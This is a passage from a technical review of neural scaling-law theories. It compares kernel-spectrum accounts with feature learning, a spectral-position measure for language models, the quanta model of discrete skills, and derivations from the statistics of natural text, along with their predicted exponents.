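To explain this gap, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, let the mixtures change during training, like the first layer of a two-layer linear network. Whether this changes the exponent depends on r = (a − 1)/b, the time exponent for a fixed kernel.

If r is above 1, feature learning lowers the loss by a constant factor but leaves the exponent at r. If r is below 1, the time exponent rises from r to

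χ = 2r/(1 + r).

When r < 1, the sum Σ vᵢ²/λᵢ is infinite. The researchers call such tasks hard because fitting the target exactly with the fixed kernel would require infinitely large coefficients. During training the weights therefore keep growing, and the kernel grows with them.

To find the new exponent, suppose the loss falls as t^(−χ). In the model, the kernel then grows as t^(1−χ), so the network makes as much progress by time t as a fixed kernel would in a time of order t^(2−χ). The fixed-kernel law gives a loss of order t^(−r(2−χ)). This must match the assumed t^(−χ), so χ = r(2 − χ), which gives χ = 2r/(1 + r). If r is above 1, the kernel stops growing and only speeds up training by a constant factor.

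The exponent always increases by less than a factor of two, and it increases most for the hardest tasks. The size exponent stays at a − 1 because the changing features remain combinations of the initial N features. The table shows the formulas' results for the worked example and for the spectrum measured on CIFAR-5M.

| Spectrum and kernel | Time exponent | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the loss |
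|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 2, fixed | 0.50 | 0.33 | 8 times |
| a = b = 2, moving | 0.67 | 0.40 | 6 times |
| a = 1.15, b = 2, fixed | 0.075 | 0.050 | 1,000,000 times |
| a = 1.15, b = 2, moving | 0.14 | 0.072 | 15,000 times |

A moving kernel also changes the best way to divide compute between model size and training time. In the last two rows, the best training time grows as N² with a fixed kernel but only as N^1.08 with a moving one. For large language models, the best split is nearly equal. A fixed kernel would require b close to 1 to produce this split, but a moving kernel produces nearly the same split with a much steeper spectrum, so we cannot infer the spectrum from the best split alone.

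In this model, the time to learn a mode with eigenvalue λ scales as λ^(−(1+r)/2). This scaling lies between two earlier results, 1/λ for a fixed kernel and the 1/√λ that Karkada and colleagues found for targets consisting of one polynomial.

Bordelon and colleagues tested the exponents on nonlinear networks with four layers of 512 units, trained on waves on the circle. They varied r by changing the target or the activation function. The theory predicted the exponents accurately on both sides of r = 1. It also worked for a million synthetic handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M, networks with strong feature learning followed the new exponent at first and later improved faster than it predicted, possibly because they had developed features that were not combinations of the initial ones. Like the decay law, these predictions assume squared loss and no adaptive optimizer.

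### Power laws without power-law eigenvalues

The loss can follow a power law even if the individual eigenvalues and target coefficients are irregular. In *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2026) prove for a random-feature model that the learnable part of the target error falls as T^(−q) exactly when the total target power in modes with eigenvalues below x scales as x^q.

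Suppose the kernel eigenvalues are λᵢ = e^(−i) and the target's power in mode i is vᵢ² = e^(−τi). By time t, the network has learned roughly ln t modes, and the power in the rest is of order t^(−τ), so the loss looks like a power law in time even though the spectrum is exponential. With the same spectrum, the loss would fall roughly exponentially in the number of examples, because n examples are enough to learn roughly n modes. To learn about the spectrum, we therefore need to compare how the loss scales with time to how it scales with data.

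The loss can also follow a power law when the target error does not. With eigenvalues i^(−0.8) and a target concentrated almost entirely in the top modes, the target error fell faster than any power of t, but noise from small batches caused the measured loss to eventually follow a power law with exponent 3/4.

Wang and colleagues also studied how the training schedule affects the loss curve. Training progress depends on the sum T of all step sizes so far, and the noise added per unit of progress depends on the step size divided by the batch size. Doubling both the step size and the batch size should therefore halve the number of steps needed to reach a given T while leaving the loss there nearly unchanged. They confirmed this on GPT-style language models with 124 million and 300 million parameters. A formula fitted to the loss under one schedule also predicted the loss under another without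 refitting.

The fitted exponent for the target error was below 1 on two text datasets. If it reflects the initial kernel, language modelling is one of the hard tasks for which feature learning can improve the scaling. But this exponent comes from the loss curve, not from a measured spectrum, so the fit supports the form of the law but does not show that kernel modes produce it.

### Where in the spectrum a language model is learning

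The kernel matrix of a language model is too large to diagonalize, since it has a row for every possible next token at every position in every text. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, introduce a single number that we can measure without it. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs, which is u − y for squared loss. Let γₖ² be the share of its squared length along eigenvector k of the empirical NTK, and μₖ the eigenvalue. The spectral position is

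χ_pos = Σₖ γₖ² μₖ / Σⱼ μⱼ.

This is the average eigenvalue in the directions that still contain error, divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. It lies between 0 and 1. In the example with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 and equal initial residuals, it starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.01 by t = 5, when nearly all the remaining error is in the slow mode.

The chain rule makes the shortcut possible. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters has squared length gᵀKg, so

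χ_pos = ‖∇_θL‖² / (‖g‖² Tr K).

Ordinary backpropagation gives the numerator, and the predictions give ‖g‖². The trace of K is the sum of the squared gradient lengths of the individual outputs. A language model has thousands of outputs per position, so Nikolaou and colleagues estimate the trace from ten random combinations of them and average the results over windows of 50 steps. In their main experiments, these measurements added an estimated 27% to 39% overhead to training. In small-batch training, they compare gradients from two different batches, so the result can be negative if learning from one batch raises the loss on the other.

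The researchers trained eight Llama 2-style models, with 1.2 million to 134 million parameters, on two million short stories from the SimpleStories dataset. They also trained seven smaller models, with up to 12.5 million parameters, to predict the next pixel in greyscale CIFAR-5M images. In both settings, the final loss followed a power law in model size. The spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training, but it levelled off earlier and at higher values in small models than in large ones. The researchers call a model's ability to keep learning from small eigenvalues its "spectral reach".

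The pattern fits the idea that model size acts as a cutoff, but a low spectral position could have other causes. If a kernel has 1,000 equal eigenvalues, χ_pos is 0.001 whatever the network has learned, so a larger model could have a lower value because its spectrum is flatter. The value could also fall during training because a few top eigenvalues grow and raise the trace. Nikolaou and colleagues address this last possibility by looking at χ_pos × Tr K, the average eigenvalue before normalization. The trace grew roughly tenfold, but the product still fell substantially.

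They also diagonalized the kernel of a 3.8-million-parameter model directly, for one text and 40 of the possible tokens. After training, the error had moved only moderately towards smaller eigenvalues, which they attribute to the small sample.

To test the role of feature learning, the researchers trained only the last layer and froze the others. Networks with pretrained frozen layers reached a lower spectral position than networks with random frozen layers, at every size and on both datasets. The trace stayed constant with the random layers because the kernel was fixed. Learned features thus let networks reach weaker modes, although the networks that reached lower positions also had generally better features for the task. Overfitting complicated this comparison, so they kept only the highest tenth of the values in each measurement window.

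Width also affects how strongly a network learns features, which could by itself explain the difference between small and large models. To test this, Nikolaou and colleagues trained image classifiers with up to 7.1 million parameters under the maximal-update parametrization, which scales initial weights and step sizes to keep the strength of feature learning the same at every width. Larger networks still reached lower spectral positions, but the test did not include language models.

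The language models were trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, while the decomposition describes the first-order effect of a plain gradient step. Because Adam preconditions the gradient, the spectral position shows where the error lies in the NTK's spectrum but not necessarily which modes the next step will reduce. The researchers also did not intervene on the spectral position to see whether the loss responds. Loss and spectral position fall together in small models, as the spectral account predicts, but these results do not give the scaling exponent.

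### Discrete skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains the same power laws without a kernel. It assumes that a model learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, such as how to continue a numbered list, and that the model either has or lacks each one. If predictions use skill k with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)) and the model learns the most frequent skills first, the loss above its floor falls as m^(−α), where m is the number of skills learned.

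If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the exponent for model size is α. If learning each skill requires a fixed number of examples that use it, rarer skills need a larger dataset, and the exponent for data is α/(α + 1). The exponent for training steps is also α/(α + 1) if the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

The quanta model's exponents for size and steps match the fixed-kernel exponents with a = b = α + 1, but its data exponent differs. In kernel regression, every example carries some information about every mode, so n examples determine about n modes. In the quanta model, each example carries information only about the skill it uses. When α = 1 (a = b = 2), the data exponent is 1 in kernel regression and 1/2 in the quanta model.

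This test is hard to apply to language models because their exponents are small. Michaud and colleagues measured a size exponent of 0.083 for Pythia, a family of open models. They left out the largest model, with 6.4 billion parameters, because it did not fit the curve. From this size exponent, the quanta model predicts a data exponent of 0.077, compared with 0.083 if the two exponents are equal. A small error in the estimate of L∞ could hide that difference.

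Michaud and colleagues' direct evidence for the quanta model comes from a toy task with 500 subtasks of different frequencies, each of which is to compute the parity of three particular bits. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the total loss fell smoothly with about the predicted exponents. In the Pythia language models, however, the loss on most tokens improved gradually over several model sizes. The quanta model can explain this if most predictions use several skills, but Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Even sudden learning would not confirm the quanta model, since modes also follow S-shaped learning curves when the kernel changes during training.

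"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looks for skills in a real language model by grouping 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their loss gradients. Many of the groups made sense, and their sizes fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The scaling of loss with model size implies an exponent of −1.083. The similarity of two gradients is closely related to the NTK, so a skill may be a group of inputs that the kernel treats as similar. In that case, the skill and kernel accounts partly describe the same structure.

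*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes a "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another and the two exponents are equal. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quanta model so that model size and the amount of unique text jointly limit the number of skills. A larger model then helps less when text is scarce. The spectral model makes the same qualitative prediction, because the smaller of n and N limits the number of modes.

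### The statistics of text

Other researchers derive the exponent from language itself. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, consider how much context a model can use. Suppose that the correlation between two tokens falls as m^(−c) with their distance m. With P tokens of training text, random fluctuations in the measured correlations are of order P^(−1/2), so the model can detect correlations only up to a distance of order P^(1/(2c)). Suppose also that the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous m tokens, approaches its limit as m^(−γ). If the model quickly learns to use all the context within reach, the loss above its floor falls as

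P^(−γ/(2c)).

For TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, γ is about 0.325. If c were 1, four times as much text would double the usable context and reduce the excess loss by about 20%.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2- and Llama-style models from scratch on TinyStories and on Wikipedia articles. The predicted exponents closely matched the measured ones, with no parameter fitted to the learning curve. The losses for different context lengths also fell on one curve after rescaling, as the theory requires. The estimate of γ relies on trained models because the uncertainty is too hard to measure by counting. However, three model designs gave consistent values.

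This is a stronger quantitative test on text than the spectral account has passed. However, it covers only the exponent for the amount of data, not those for model size or training time. *Deriving neural scaling laws* also relies on the model learning quickly within the usable context, which its researchers expect to fail for kernel methods, where each additional token of context adds dimensions. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) instead starts from the power-law frequencies of words and derives scaling laws by working out how vocabulary and information grow with the length of a text.

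| Account | Model size | Data | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel, a ≤ 2b + 1 | a − 1 | a − 1 | r = (a − 1)/b |
| Moving kernel, hard tasks | a − 1 | not compared here | 2r/(1 + r) |
| Quanta | α | α/(α + 1) | α/(α + 1) |
| Text statistics | none | γ/(2c) | none |

Measuring one exponent cannot distinguish these accounts, because each has at least one quantity that could be adjusted to match it. A better test would use synthetic languages, in which researchers can vary γ and c independently, to make the accounts' predictions differ. If the data exponent followed γ/(2c) while the initial kernel's a stayed the same, the fixed-kernel account would fail. Another test would estimate a and b for a language model's kernel before training and compare the predicted exponents with the measured ones, as Bordelon and colleagues did for images. But for a large language model, a single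 batch can have more than 100 million outputs, so the full kernel matrix would have more than 10¹⁶ entries. Spectral position can be computed without that matrix, but it is a single average over the spectrum, so it cannot determine both a and b.
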